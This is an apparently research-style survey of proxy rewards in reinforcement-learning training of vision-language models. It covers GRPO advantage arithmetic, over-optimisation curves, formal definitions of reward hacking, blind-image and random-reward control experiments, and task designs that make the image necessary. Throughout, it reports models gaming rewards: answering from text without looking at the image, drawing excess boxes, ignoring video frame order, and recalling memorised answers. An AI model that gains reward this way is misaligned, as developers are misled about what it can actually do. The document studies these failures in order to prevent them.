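# Proxy rewards in vision-language training: how to choose objectives that resist over-optimisation and shortcuts

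## What is a proxy reward, and how does training on one go wrong?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images or video together with text and writes text in reply. People use such models to read charts and receipts, find objects in photographs and solve geometry problems from diagrams. Developers increasingly finish training these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. That number is called a proxy reward because it stands in for the intended objective, the skill the developer wants. Training pushes the reward up whether or not the skill improves, and much current research examines which properties of a reward make the two improve together.

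### From pixels to text

Most vision-language models have three parts. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced a simple example, LLaVA. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that describe its patches. A projector, which in LLaVA is a single matrix, converts each feature vector into one of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes the picture and word vectors as one sequence and predicts the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

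*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes two stages of training for this design. In the first, the projector learns from captioned images while the encoder and the language model stay frozen. In the second, the projector and at least part of the language model learn from a large collection of instructions and replies about images, many of which GPT-4 wrote. By then the language model has already learned a great deal from text alone, and nothing in the architecture makes its reply depend on the image when the question's wording is enough to produce an answer.

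### Why training needs a stand-in

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each of a very large number of responses. Ideally, an expert would judge every response against its image, but nobody can afford that at this scale. Often nobody can write the judgement as a formula either, because qualities such as helpfulness are hard to quantify. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats text generation as a decision problem in which everything is known except the reward: the state is the text so far, an action adds a token, and no predefined rule determines success.

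Developers compress what they want into a score they can compute, called a proxy reward. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort proxy rewards by the source of the score, which may be a reward model trained to predict human preferences, another AI model acting as judge, or a fixed rule such as a match with a known answer (a verifiable reward). In every case, they argue, the compression gives the same score to behaviours that the developer would want to tell apart. For example, a valid proof and an invented one can earn the same reward if they have the same last line. They call this the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. It is more a way of organising known failures than a measured law, but the problem of equal scores comes up constantly with images.

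The rewards in *Youtu-VL* (2026) illustrate this compression. For locating an object, the reward compares the model's box with a human-drawn one by intersection over union, the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A score of 0.5 or more gets the full reward, and a lower score gets a proportionally smaller one. For large counts, the reward depends on the relative error. For reading documents and charts, it depends on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the output into the reference. For open-ended instructions, a judge model scores the response using a rubric. Two further terms penalise mixed languages and endless repetition. These choices are sensible, but all of them lose information. For example, a box that scores 0.51 gets the same reward as a perfect one.

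Fixed rules became popular partly because developers distrusted learned reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a text model whose recipe many image projects copied, used only rule-based accuracy and format rewards for reasoning tasks. It reports that learned reward models were open to reward hacking in large training runs. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the intended objective. Wang and colleagues argue that verifiable rewards are also flawed, because a rule that checks the final answer ignores how the model reached it.

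### One training step, with numbers

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate how much reward to expect on each prompt. GRPO drops that network and compares the model's answers with one another.

Take a photograph of a car park and the question of how many red cars it shows. The model writes five complete responses, or rollouts. One has the right number and four do not, so a rule that matches the answer gives rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage by subtracting the group mean $\mu$ and dividing by the group standard deviation $\sigma$:

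$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The mean reward is 0.2. The squared distances from it are 0.64 once and 0.04 four times, which average 0.16, so the standard deviation is 0.4. The correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 2, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, so the update raises the probability of the correct response's tokens quite strongly and lowers that of the four wrong responses' tokens a little. The loss also penalises KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy.

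If all five rollouts are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. The same happens if all five are correct. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that when $k$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, the update is the contrast between the average correct and the average incorrect response, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. With one success in five the multiplier is 0.4, with two or three it is 0.49, and with none or five it is zero. The weights may still move slightly when the advantages are all zero because, as *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out, the KL penalty does not vanish with them.

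How often does a group contain both right and wrong answers? If the model succeeds with probability $p$ and the rollouts are independent, all $G$ are right with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. So

$$P(\text{mixed group}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With five rollouts, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is 0.94 for a question the model gets right half the time and 0.41 for one it gets right a tenth of the time. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) uses the same expression for multimodal training. With eight rollouts, according to *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026), the chance stays above one half for success rates between about 0.08 and 0.92, so only very easy or very hard questions usually give no training signal. Such questions are common. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 text-only maths problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups of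 eight that give no signal at 44%.

A reward can match the intended skill perfectly and still train nothing, because the model never earns it. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by training models to reproduce a particular film quotation. A model that began with about a 3.5% chance of producing the quotation made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned it. A smaller model that began at about 0.5% never learned it.

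### Noise, shortcuts and over-optimisation

Rewards that do produce a signal can fail in several ways, and it helps to keep them apart, because the cures differ.

Sometimes the reward is merely noisy. Suppose the task is to read the total on a photographed receipt, and the matching routine ignores decimal points, so a rollout that misreads 12.50 as 1250 passes. In a group of five with one correct answer, this error changes the rewards from 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 to 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The misreading's advantage rises from −0.5 to +1.22, and the correct reading's falls from 2 to 1.22. With a judge model, the error is more often random variation in the score. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that an advantage keeps the right sign when errors are independent and normally distributed. If the errors are as large as the real spread in quality, the advantage of a response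 one standard deviation above the mean of a group of five keeps the right sign about 87% of the time. Most responses are closer to the mean, and their advantages keep the right sign less often.

A shortcut is a different failure, in which the model earns the reward without using the skill the task was meant to require. This can happen even when the reward is accurate every time. For example, a model asked the colour of a banana in a photograph can answer "yellow" without using the picture, and that answer is very likely correct and earns the full reward. Wang and colleagues call this perception bypass. The training score and accuracy on similar questions both rise, so the failure stays hidden until someone tests the model on a green banana.

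Over-optimisation is training on a proxy past the point where the intended objective stops improving or falls. *VLM-R1* (2025) reports a case in which a model with 3 billion parameters was trained to draw boxes around named objects. The reward was mean average precision, a standard detection score that reflects both how many objects the boxes find and how many of the boxes are right. The model began producing too many boxes. Its score fell from 14.2 before training to 11.8 after it on a filtered version of COCO, a common detection benchmark, and from 25.46 to 21.68 on a second benchmark, OVDEval. These figures compare only the start and end of training, so they don't show when the scores peaked. *VLM-R1* then multiplied the reward by the number of true objects divided by the number of predicted boxes, capped at 1, so that drawing twelve boxes for three objects would earn only a quarter of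 the credit. The scores after training rose to 21.1 on COCO and 31.01 on OVDEval. The COCO score is also a mean average precision, but it is computed over a whole collection of images rather than one response at a time, so a proxy can diverge from its target even when the two have the same name.

Reward hacking covers both shortcuts and over-optimisation, which often occur together. "Shortcut" describes how the model earns the reward, while "over-optimisation" describes what happens to the intended objective as training continues. Ordinary noise in the proxy does not count as either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise. The true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy, at half the rate if the noise and the true reward have equal variance, but it would keep rising.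 For the true reward to fall, the proxy must have systematic errors that training can exploit, or noise that is less well behaved.

### The curve and the definition

Gao and colleagues also measured the fall, and their curve is the historical reference point for the whole subject. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the amounts they needed, so they appointed a large reward model as the "gold" standard and let it label pairs of responses. On those labels they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a text-only language model against each proxy. The gold score rose at first and later declined while the proxy score went on climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

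$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so a smaller $\beta$ lets training go further before it does harm. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more preference data also helped. A KL penalty turned out to work like stopping early: training settled sooner, but the best gold score attainable at a given distance did not improve. Gao and colleagues warned that this last result might depend on their settings.

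The curve has held up reasonably well for proxies learned from preferences over text. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted the same formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats it as the closest precedent for work on how far a given amount of preference data allows training to go. Wang and colleagues call the decline a "structural guarantee" of optimising compressed objectives, but these experiments don't support so strong a claim. They cover only proxies learned from text preferences, so whether a fixed rule for image answers produces the same curve needs to be tested separately.

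Could a designer find a proxy for which the decline is impossible? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question an exact form. Call a model's way of choosing responses its policy. A proxy is unhackable if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected true reward. Formally, no two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ may exist with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

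where $J$ is the expected reward. Their example is a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value. A proxy that counts only two of the rooms is unhackable. One that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, and the owner would rank them the other way round.

The same arithmetic applies to a photograph with three equally important facts to report. A reward must check at least two of them to be safe in this sense. With ten equally important facts, however, even a reward that checks eight is hackable, because a reply that gets only the two unchecked facts right is worth more than a reply that gets only one checked fact right, yet it scores lower.

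The problem is worse when the policy can choose at random, as a language model does when it samples words. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, or if both rank every policy identically. No practical image reward will meet that standard. The researchers concede that the definition is conservative, since a proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite order, even if training would never move from one to the other.

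In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) find that definition too restrictive and propose another, which starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their definition, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition is closer to something an experimenter can check. The box-drawing model, which finished below its starting point, shows this kind of loss.

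### What images add, and two proposed remedies

All of this applies to text-only models too. Images add a difficulty of their own, which is plain from the way *HopChain* (2026) writes out the standard reward for vision-language training:

$$R(o, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if response } o \text{ is equivalent to answer } a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model receives a picture and a question, but the check only compares one piece of text with another, so it ignores the image. Two rollouts that give the right answer, one by reading the chart and one by guessing from the wording, get the same reward and therefore the same advantage. Guessing can also produce training updates. On a four-option question, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so by the formula above, five such guesses form a mixed group, which produces an update, with probability 0.76. If the wording holds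 no clue to the answer, these updates cancel out over many questions. But the wording often does hold a clue, because people tend to ask about typical things and describe much of the picture in the question. The updates then add up, training the model to answer from the text.

One proposed remedy is to increase information density by making the reward reveal more about each response, chiefly by checking more separate facts and grading them more finely. As the robot example shows, training can sacrifice what the proxy leaves out, so a proxy that leaves out less reduces this risk. Density also helps with silent groups, because five wrong answers no longer tie if they earn different amounts of partial credit. Clay and colleagues found that a sufficiently dense and correct reward could teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produced. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement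 Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports that reward density significantly affects how often hacking occurs in Atari games and simulated robots, but this evidence is indirect because those tasks are very different from answering questions about photographs. The box-drawing experiment suggests that density alone can't be relied on. The model scored 11.8 on COCO when the reward was mean average precision over several overlap thresholds, against 11.4 with the coarser reward that used a single threshold. Performance recovered with a penalty aimed at the particular exploit.

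The other property is input grounding, the degree to which earning the reward depends on information found only in the image. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turn it into a design rule: visual evidence must be necessary for a correct answer, and the task must remain learnable. The second condition is the mixed-group problem again, since a question that requires the image produces no signal if the model always gets it wrong. Grounding targets shortcuts, and it's less clear that it does anything about over-optimisation. The reward for drawing boxes around objects went wrong even though the task requires the image. Designers also can't assume that an ordinary image task is well grounded. Ye and colleagues tested models with real images after blind training, which withholds the image. These models achieved roughly half of the gain from real-image training at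 3 billion parameters and nearly four fifths at 7 billion.

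## How much reward can a model earn without seeing the image?

Blind training is a control experiment in which a researcher repeats a training run with the same questions, answers, reward and settings, but removes the images or replaces each one with something uninformative, such as a black rectangle. The researcher then tests both models on the same questions with real images. The blind gain is the improvement from the blind run. If it nearly matches the gain from normal training, the model learned little from the training images that the test can detect.

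A large blind gain doesn't mean that the trained model ignores images. Whether a model uses the image at test and whether it learned from images in training are separate questions, and each needs its own experiment. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, ran both. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, on 2,100 problems from a geometry dataset called Geometry3K, and averaged its accuracy over four tests of visual mathematics. The version with 7 billion parameters scored as follows:

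| Model | Tested with real images | Tested with blank images |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.89 | 29.20 |
| Trained with real images | 53.52 | 30.68 |
| Trained with blank images | 53.15 | 31.54 |

Blanking the test images lowers the blind-trained model's score by 21.6 points, almost exactly as much as it lowers the starting model's. So the blind-trained model still relies heavily on images at test time, even though it was given none during reinforcement learning. It had learned to use them earlier, and blind training did not remove that ability.

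The first column of scores answers the question about training. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEEPHYS PRO*, express the comparison as a ratio, where $A_0$ is the accuracy before training:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{A_{\text{blind}} - A_0}{A_{\text{normal}} - A_0}$$

Here the ratio is 2.26 / 2.63, or 0.86. Most of the gain needed no training images.

The reward available without the image can be small even when the blind gain on other tests is large. With blank images, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 9.7% of the Geometry3K problems before training and 14.1% after. If its rollouts succeed at the starting rate, at most about 40% of groups of five produce any signal, by the mixed-group formula.

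### A physics test in four versions

Xiang and colleagues built a test, SeePhys Pro, to measure how much accuracy a model loses when information moves from text into images. It contains 1,000 physics problems, each in four versions. The first states everything in text. The second moves the system's structure, such as how a circuit is connected, into a diagram and leaves the quantities in the text. The third adds the quantities to the diagram. The fourth puts the whole problem into a single image, with the problem statement handwritten. Annotators redrew and edited the problems by hand to keep the physics and the answer the same across versions.

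Across the models tested, average accuracy fell from 49.2% on the text version to 35.8% on the all-image version. The largest single drop, 7.4 points, came when the quantities moved onto the diagram. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.4% to 53.0%. 100 Chinese high-school students, who took a subset of 200 problems, scored 54.0% on the text version and 56.0% on the all-image version. If training on images improves visual skill, it should narrow the models' gap between the two versions.

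For training, the researchers collected about 8,000 physics problems and 22,000 maths problems that another model, GPT-5-mini, had judged to need their images. They trained two vision-language models with a reward for the correct final answer, once with the real images and once with black ones. These are the physics results for the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, always tested with real images:

| Qwen3-VL-4B | Text version | All-image version | Gap |
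|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| Trained with real images | 18.3 | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| Trained with black images | 20.9 | 13.0 | 7.9 |

Blind training beat normal training on both versions, but the gap widened after both kinds of training. Some widening is to be expected, because a gap in percentage points tends to grow when all the scores rise. The all-image score fell from 65% of the text score before training to 59% after normal training and 62% after blind training. These results suggest that real images didn't help close the gap here, but not that either kind of training damaged vision.

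The pattern varied on tests from other sources. On two maths tests, MathVerse and MMK12, blind training often produced much of the gain that normal training did, and sometimes matched or slightly exceeded it. On two physics tests, PhyX and OlympiadBench, normal training was clearly better for the smaller model, so that model did learn something from the images. These comparisons use peak gains, which are calculated from the best score at any checkpoint. The highest of many noisy scores tends to exceed the true value, so a small positive peak gain is weak evidence of learning.

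### Where the blind gain comes from

Xiang and colleagues argue that a model can learn from problems without their diagrams, even though any single problem may be unsolvable that way, because thousands of problems share regularities in their wording, answer options, formulas and typical answers. They tested this explanation with four controls.

In one experiment, the researchers deleted increasing amounts of text from the blind training problems. Qwen3-VL-4B's peak blind gain on MathVerse fell from about 26.6 points with a quarter of the text deleted to nearly zero with all of it deleted. On MMK12, it fell from about 19.0 points to less than one. The physics results were noisier, but deleting all the text again brought the gains on PhysReason and SeePhys Pro close to zero. They conclude that leftover text is the main source of the blind gain.

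The experiment supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show how the model uses the text. With a black image and no words, the model has nothing to guess from or reason about, so the gain would disappear whether the model had been learning to exploit clues or practising physics. Xiang and colleagues list both answer habits and general reasoning practice among the likely causes.

Deleting one kind of text at a time is more informative. In maths, the answer options were a visible source of shortcuts, especially for the smaller model. This makes sense because a model can often rule out an option without solving the problem, for instance when the option has an impossible size. In physics, removing numbers, options or formulas could reduce the gain, but the gain remained after most of these deletions, so no single element explained it. If the physics gain comes from shortcuts, they consist of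 many weak clues, and a designer couldn't remove them just by making multiple-choice questions open-ended.

Xiang and colleagues also varied the share of masked images from 10% to 90%. The early gains stayed positive across that range, with no steady rise or fall. This counts against the idea that the gain is peculiar to training only on black images, though these were also peak gains.

The remaining control tests whether formatting explains the gains. The prompt asks the model to mark its final answer in a fixed way, and a model that learns to comply may score better without solving anything new. The researchers therefore counted only the improvement after the format reward had reached 90%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still gained about 21.2 points on MMK12 with normal training and 19.1 with blind training. On the MathVerse questions that depend on the diagram, it gained 9.6 points with normal training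 and 3.9 with blind training. The MMK12 gains are too large for formatting to explain. The 3.9-point gain is less certain, because up to a tenth of the responses could still have been improving in format. The MathVerse result is also the best evidence in these controls that training images matter, since they account for more than half of the gain from normal training after formatting had largely settled.

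### Wrong pictures, missing questions and no pictures at all

Zhang and colleagues also corrupted the input in two other ways. They paired each geometry problem with a random image from the dataset, and separately kept the right image but removed the conditions and the question from the text, often leaving only an instruction to answer step by step. Normal training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average score from 39.72 to 44.74. Training with blank images, random images or missing text raised it to between 42.25 and 42.45, about half the normal gain. For the 7-billion-parameter model, all three came within a point of normal training, and training with random images scored slightly higher, at 54.23 against 53.52.

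The small lead for random pictures is probably not worth explaining, since the comparison gives one score per configuration and the difference may be noise. The broader result looks solid because it is close to the half and nearly four fifths that Ye and colleagues measured at the same two model sizes. The result also depends on the training data. When Zhang and colleagues used a mixed set of 7,000 visual maths problems, the smaller model got 83% of its normal gain from blank images, compared with 50% on Geometry3K. A blind ratio therefore describes a particular combination of model, dataset and test, not vision-language training in general.

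Deleting all the text eliminated the gain in SeePhys Pro's text-deletion control, but the missing-text run still produced a gain because Zhang and colleagues left the diagrams in place. Geometry diagrams often include the given lengths and angles, and a question mark or arrow can show what to find. Either text or diagrams alone can apparently support the training, as long as they preserve some of the problem.

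Training can also leave out images altogether. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model from the French company Mistral. It started as a model that could already read images, and was then trained with reinforcement learning on text-only maths and programming problems. Afterwards, it did no worse on most visual tests and clearly better on some. Its score rose by 5 points to 70% on MMMU, a collection of university-level questions with images; by 4.4 points to 57.9% on the standard form of MMMU-Pro, a harder successor; and by 12 points to 52.1% on a form of MMMU-Pro that shows the question itself inside the image. The largest improvements came on science questions that need reasoning in text.

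### Shortcut or skill?

The Magistral result is hard to attribute to the shortcuts that worry people in visual training. The training problems were complete without pictures, so the model never had to guess at a missing image. The researchers had also rewritten every multiple-choice question in the maths training set to make checking more reliable and the problems harder. An ability to reason at length most likely carried over to the visual tests, where it helps once the model has read the picture.

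Some of the blind gain in the other experiments is of the same kind. Blind training more than doubled the score on the text version of SeePhys Pro, where the words describe the entire problem. Exploiting a missing diagram can't help on a problem that needs no diagram, although the model may have picked up habits about answers and format. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their MathVerse scores. Both normal training and training with blank images mainly improved what the model did with words. On questions whose text contains most of the information, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 54.82% to 59.77% with normal training and to 58.76% with blank images. On questions that rely mostly on the diagram, it rose from 45.81% to only 47.46% with normal training and 47.21% with blank images.

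When the test images are blank too, the blind-trained model has hardly any advantage over the normally trained one. It scored 0.9 points higher at 7 billion parameters and 0.7 points lower at 3 billion. If blind training had mainly taught the model to guess from incomplete questions, its advantage here should have been large.

The evidence for shortcuts comes mainly from the answer options and from the design of SeePhys Pro, which drew its training and test problems from the same pool of textbooks and exams, though no problem appears in both. Habits that fit this pool would raise the test score but be of little use elsewhere. Scores also rose on outside tests, so such habits can't explain all of the blind gain. None of these experiments measures how much of that gain comes from skill and how much from shortcuts. Tests on scenes that contradict the usual answer would help, because guesses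 should fail there and sound reasoning about the picture should not.

Better reasoning is useful, but if a text-only reward improves it just as much, the expensive image data added nothing.

### When a video model stops depending on frame order

Blind training compares the ends of two runs. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, instead followed reliance on the input step by step during training. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, learned to answer questions about videos. For every response, Xu also obtained the model's answer to the same video with its frames in random order. A correct answer that didn't change under shuffling counted as a shortcut, and the reward subtracted a penalty for it:

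$$r = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f - \lambda h$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer, $f$ is 1 for the required format, and $h$ is 1 for a correct answer that stays the same after shuffling. Xu varied the penalty strength, $\lambda$, and measured how often answers stayed the same on 640 separate five-option questions about the order of events.

With no penalty, the share of unchanged answers stayed around 0.75 to 0.78 for the first 16 steps, then climbed to about 0.91 within roughly a dozen more. A second run with a different random seed gave almost the same result. With $\lambda = 1$, the share peaked at about 0.89 and later fell to 0.67. With $\lambda = 2$, the penalty suppressed the rise early, and the share settled around 0.48 with larger fluctuations.

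Accuracy fell as well, from 0.82 with no penalty to 0.61 and then 0.55. Xu interprets the drop as the loss of correct answers that the model had reached through the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the reward favours a wrong answer over a correct one that stays the same under shuffling. At $\lambda = 1$, a correct, well-formatted answer that doesn't change earns 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. At $\lambda = 2$, the correct answer earns −1. Better use of the image made up for only part of the loss. Correct answers that did change under shuffling rose from about 4% of the questions to 17%, while overall accuracy dropped by 27 points.

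The unpenalised model may still have been using the frames. Shuffling leaves every frame intact, so a model can use their content in detail, ignore their order and still give a stable answer. About three quarters of the answers were stable even before the jump. Because the diagnostic uses the same shuffling as the penalty, it can't distinguish a model that follows events from one that has merely learned to change its answer when the frames look jumbled.

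Xu's claim that there is a critical window for intervening also calls for caution. Adding the penalty for 50 steps before the jump brought the share down to 0.60, while adding it after the jump left the share between 0.78 and 0.88. But in the run with $\lambda = 1$, the penalty applied from the start, and the shortcut still formed before it receded. Each penalised setting was also run only once, on one model. The study does show that reliance on frame order can change within a few training steps, which a comparison of start and finish would miss. Other objectives that reward reliance on the image also risk rewarding instability.

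### Rewards that carry no information

Random rewards provide a complementary control to blind training, which removes the image but keeps an accurate reward. The model sees the full input, and a coin toss decides whether each rollout earns 1 or 0. Every response then has an expected advantage of zero, so training should not consistently improve the model. Yet *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a report by Shao and colleagues of large gains from random rewards for Qwen2.5-Math, a text-only maths model. Several other model families did not gain similarly. The paper also cites Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent improvement and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

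One explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during its original training. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that uninformative or wrong rewards push Qwen2.5-Math into recalling stored answers. They tracked perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to a text. During training with incorrect rewards, the perplexity of the answers to MATH-500, a common maths test, fell while that of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, two model families without signs of having memorised the test, both rose. Yan and colleagues could also raise or lower Qwen's performance on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening the signals of certain neurons. This is good evidence for recall in this model. However, performance also improved slightly on a test they consider free of leaks, and the same questions improved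 there under correct, incorrect and random rewards. They attribute this to formatting and existing ability.

Another possible cause is clipping, which the training algorithm GRPO uses to limit how far one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Shao and colleagues suggested that this favours whatever the model already tends to write. But when Chen and colleagues turned clipping off, Qwen2.5-Math often improved, while runs with clipping could decline. They also found that clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. Clipping is therefore unlikely to be the cause in this model.

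They propose that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do less harm when they mislabel those models' responses. For a group of $G$ rollouts with $n_c$ correct, they calculate the average advantage that correct responses lose to mislabelling as $n_c(G - n_c)/G$. In a group of 16, this loss is 4 when half the responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, but it is also 1.75 when only two are. In every case, it equals the whole advantage that accurate rewards would have given the correct responses. The formula may explain why random rewards disrupt strong models less, but it doesn't explain why those models would improve. The effect isn't confined to the Qwen maths models, since a distilled Llama model trained without clipping rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 before training collapsed at around step 150.

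Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, examine how the learner's state affects its gains from random rewards. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on identical responses with identical random rewards, in 16 paired runs. One checkpoint came from the end of the model's main training and the other from slightly later, after the developers had begun adding more focused data. With responses from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier learner gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With responses from the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7. Memorised answers are an unlikely cause because the problems were newly generated arithmetic, and response quality can't explain the difference between the learners because both received the same responses.

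In their other experiment, which resembles blind training, they replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no evaluation exceeded 23%. Evidently, a reminder of the type of task is enough for some models to start using abilities they already have. The best run makes the method look better than it is, though, because choosing it requires the correct answers. Across twelve later checkpoints, the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, so training with them is unreliable.

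These explanations can all hold, in different models. The experiments behind them used text-only models, so they don't show how much a vision-language model would gain from random rewards. They do suggest that some blind gains could come from recalling memorised test problems. SeePhys Pro and Zhang and colleagues both trained Qwen models, and Yan and colleagues found signs of memorised test problems in two Qwen text models. Recall is less likely on SeePhys Pro's own test, because its annotators changed the variables and scenarios of the problems they collected, but it could contribute to gains on older public tests. Training with real images and coin-toss rewards, alongside a blind run, would show how much of the gain appears even when the reward carries no information about the answer.

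## How can a task be built so that the reward requires the image?

A designer who wants a model to learn from images can change the reward, or can keep the reward and change the questions. Ye and colleagues took the second course in *Same Reward, Different Skills*. They first measured what an ordinary task trains. On Geometry3K, they gave the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL each question with its diagram, with a written caption of the diagram, with a grey canvas or with nothing at all. The reward was for a correct answer, and each condition had three runs. The untrained model solved 0.175 of the 601 test problems. These are the gains when every model sees the real diagrams at test:

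| Training input | Gain in accuracy | Share of the real-image gain |
|---|---|---|
| Real image | 0.238 | 1 |
| Caption | 0.171 | 0.72 |
| No image | 0.137 | 0.57 |
| Grey canvas | 0.125 | 0.52 |

At 7 billion parameters, training on real images raised the number of solved problems from 141 to 290, and training on grey canvases raised it to 257. The grey run therefore recovered 78% of the gain, though with one run per condition the 95% interval is 64% to 92%.

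Part of the blind gain could come from learning to state an answer clearly, since the untrained smaller model gave no usable answer to 104 of the problems. But on the other 497, training with grey images still produced 51% of the gain from training with real images.

### What geometry training improved

To find out which skills had changed, Ye and colleagues split reading a coordinate plot into three levels of difficulty. In cued readout, an arrow marks a point and the model only has to read its value. In the locating task, the question names a point, and the model must find it before reading its coordinate. They call this task "grounding", which is narrower than input grounding as a property of rewards. In discovery, the question gives only a relation, such as "the lowest point", so the model must also work out which point is meant.

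The tests of the first two skills use pairs of images with the same question but different answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Geometry training improved cued readout, the reading of marked values, almost as much without diagrams as with them. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 0.143 from training on real images and 0.138 from training on grey canvases. On locating, it gained 0.018 from real images, which is statistically equivalent to no change by the study's margin, and lost 0.028 from grey canvases.

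The larger model's locating score, by contrast, rose by 0.035 with real images and by 0.012 with grey ones, and only the first change was statistically distinguishable from zero. So real images contributed something to this score, even though blind training reproduced most of the benchmark gain.

Longer training made the smaller model worse at locating. Ye and colleagues trained it for 400 steps with real images, this time also updating the image encoder, in two independent runs:

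| Step | Geometry3K accuracy (run 1 / run 2) | Locating accuracy (run 1 / run 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 / 0.175 | 0.455 / 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.431 / 0.428 | 0.477 / 0.465 |
| 200 | 0.483 / 0.496 | 0.450 / 0.447 |
| 400 | 0.436 / 0.453 | 0.407 / 0.413 |

By step 400, the benchmark score was still far above its starting point, but the model's performance at locating things in images had fallen clearly below its own. This is over-optimisation if the developer cares about locating. A developer who watched only the benchmark would probably have kept the checkpoint from step 200, where locating was still close to its starting level. The overall score also doesn't show how many individual answers changed. Between steps 100 and 400 of the first run, 137 of the 601 problems switched between right and wrong, for a net gain of three correct answers.

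The cause is uncertain, because these runs differed from the shorter ones in having a trainable encoder, an unfiltered set of problems and a reward for format, as well as more steps. A model can lose some locating ability without a trainable encoder. The three grey-trained runs had frozen encoders, and each lost between 45 and 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, mostly the same ones. On 40 images in those pairs, all three runs were wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 39. In 14 of these cases, they answered 1 when the correct answer was −1. Models trained on real images often made the same mistakes, so the cause is more likely to be something in the language model's training than the content of the training images.

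*Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found related losses in open reasoning models, which had become worse at perception and at staying faithful to their input after training with verifiable rewards.

### Measuring whether a task needs the image

Ye and colleagues call their design rule, that the image be necessary and the task learnable, visual resolvability. They check both conditions before training by sampling 16 responses to each question with its image and 16 without. If the untrained model succeeds at rate $b_i$ with the image and $q_i$ without it, then the image's contribution to question $i$ is

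$$\Delta q_i = b_i - q_i$$

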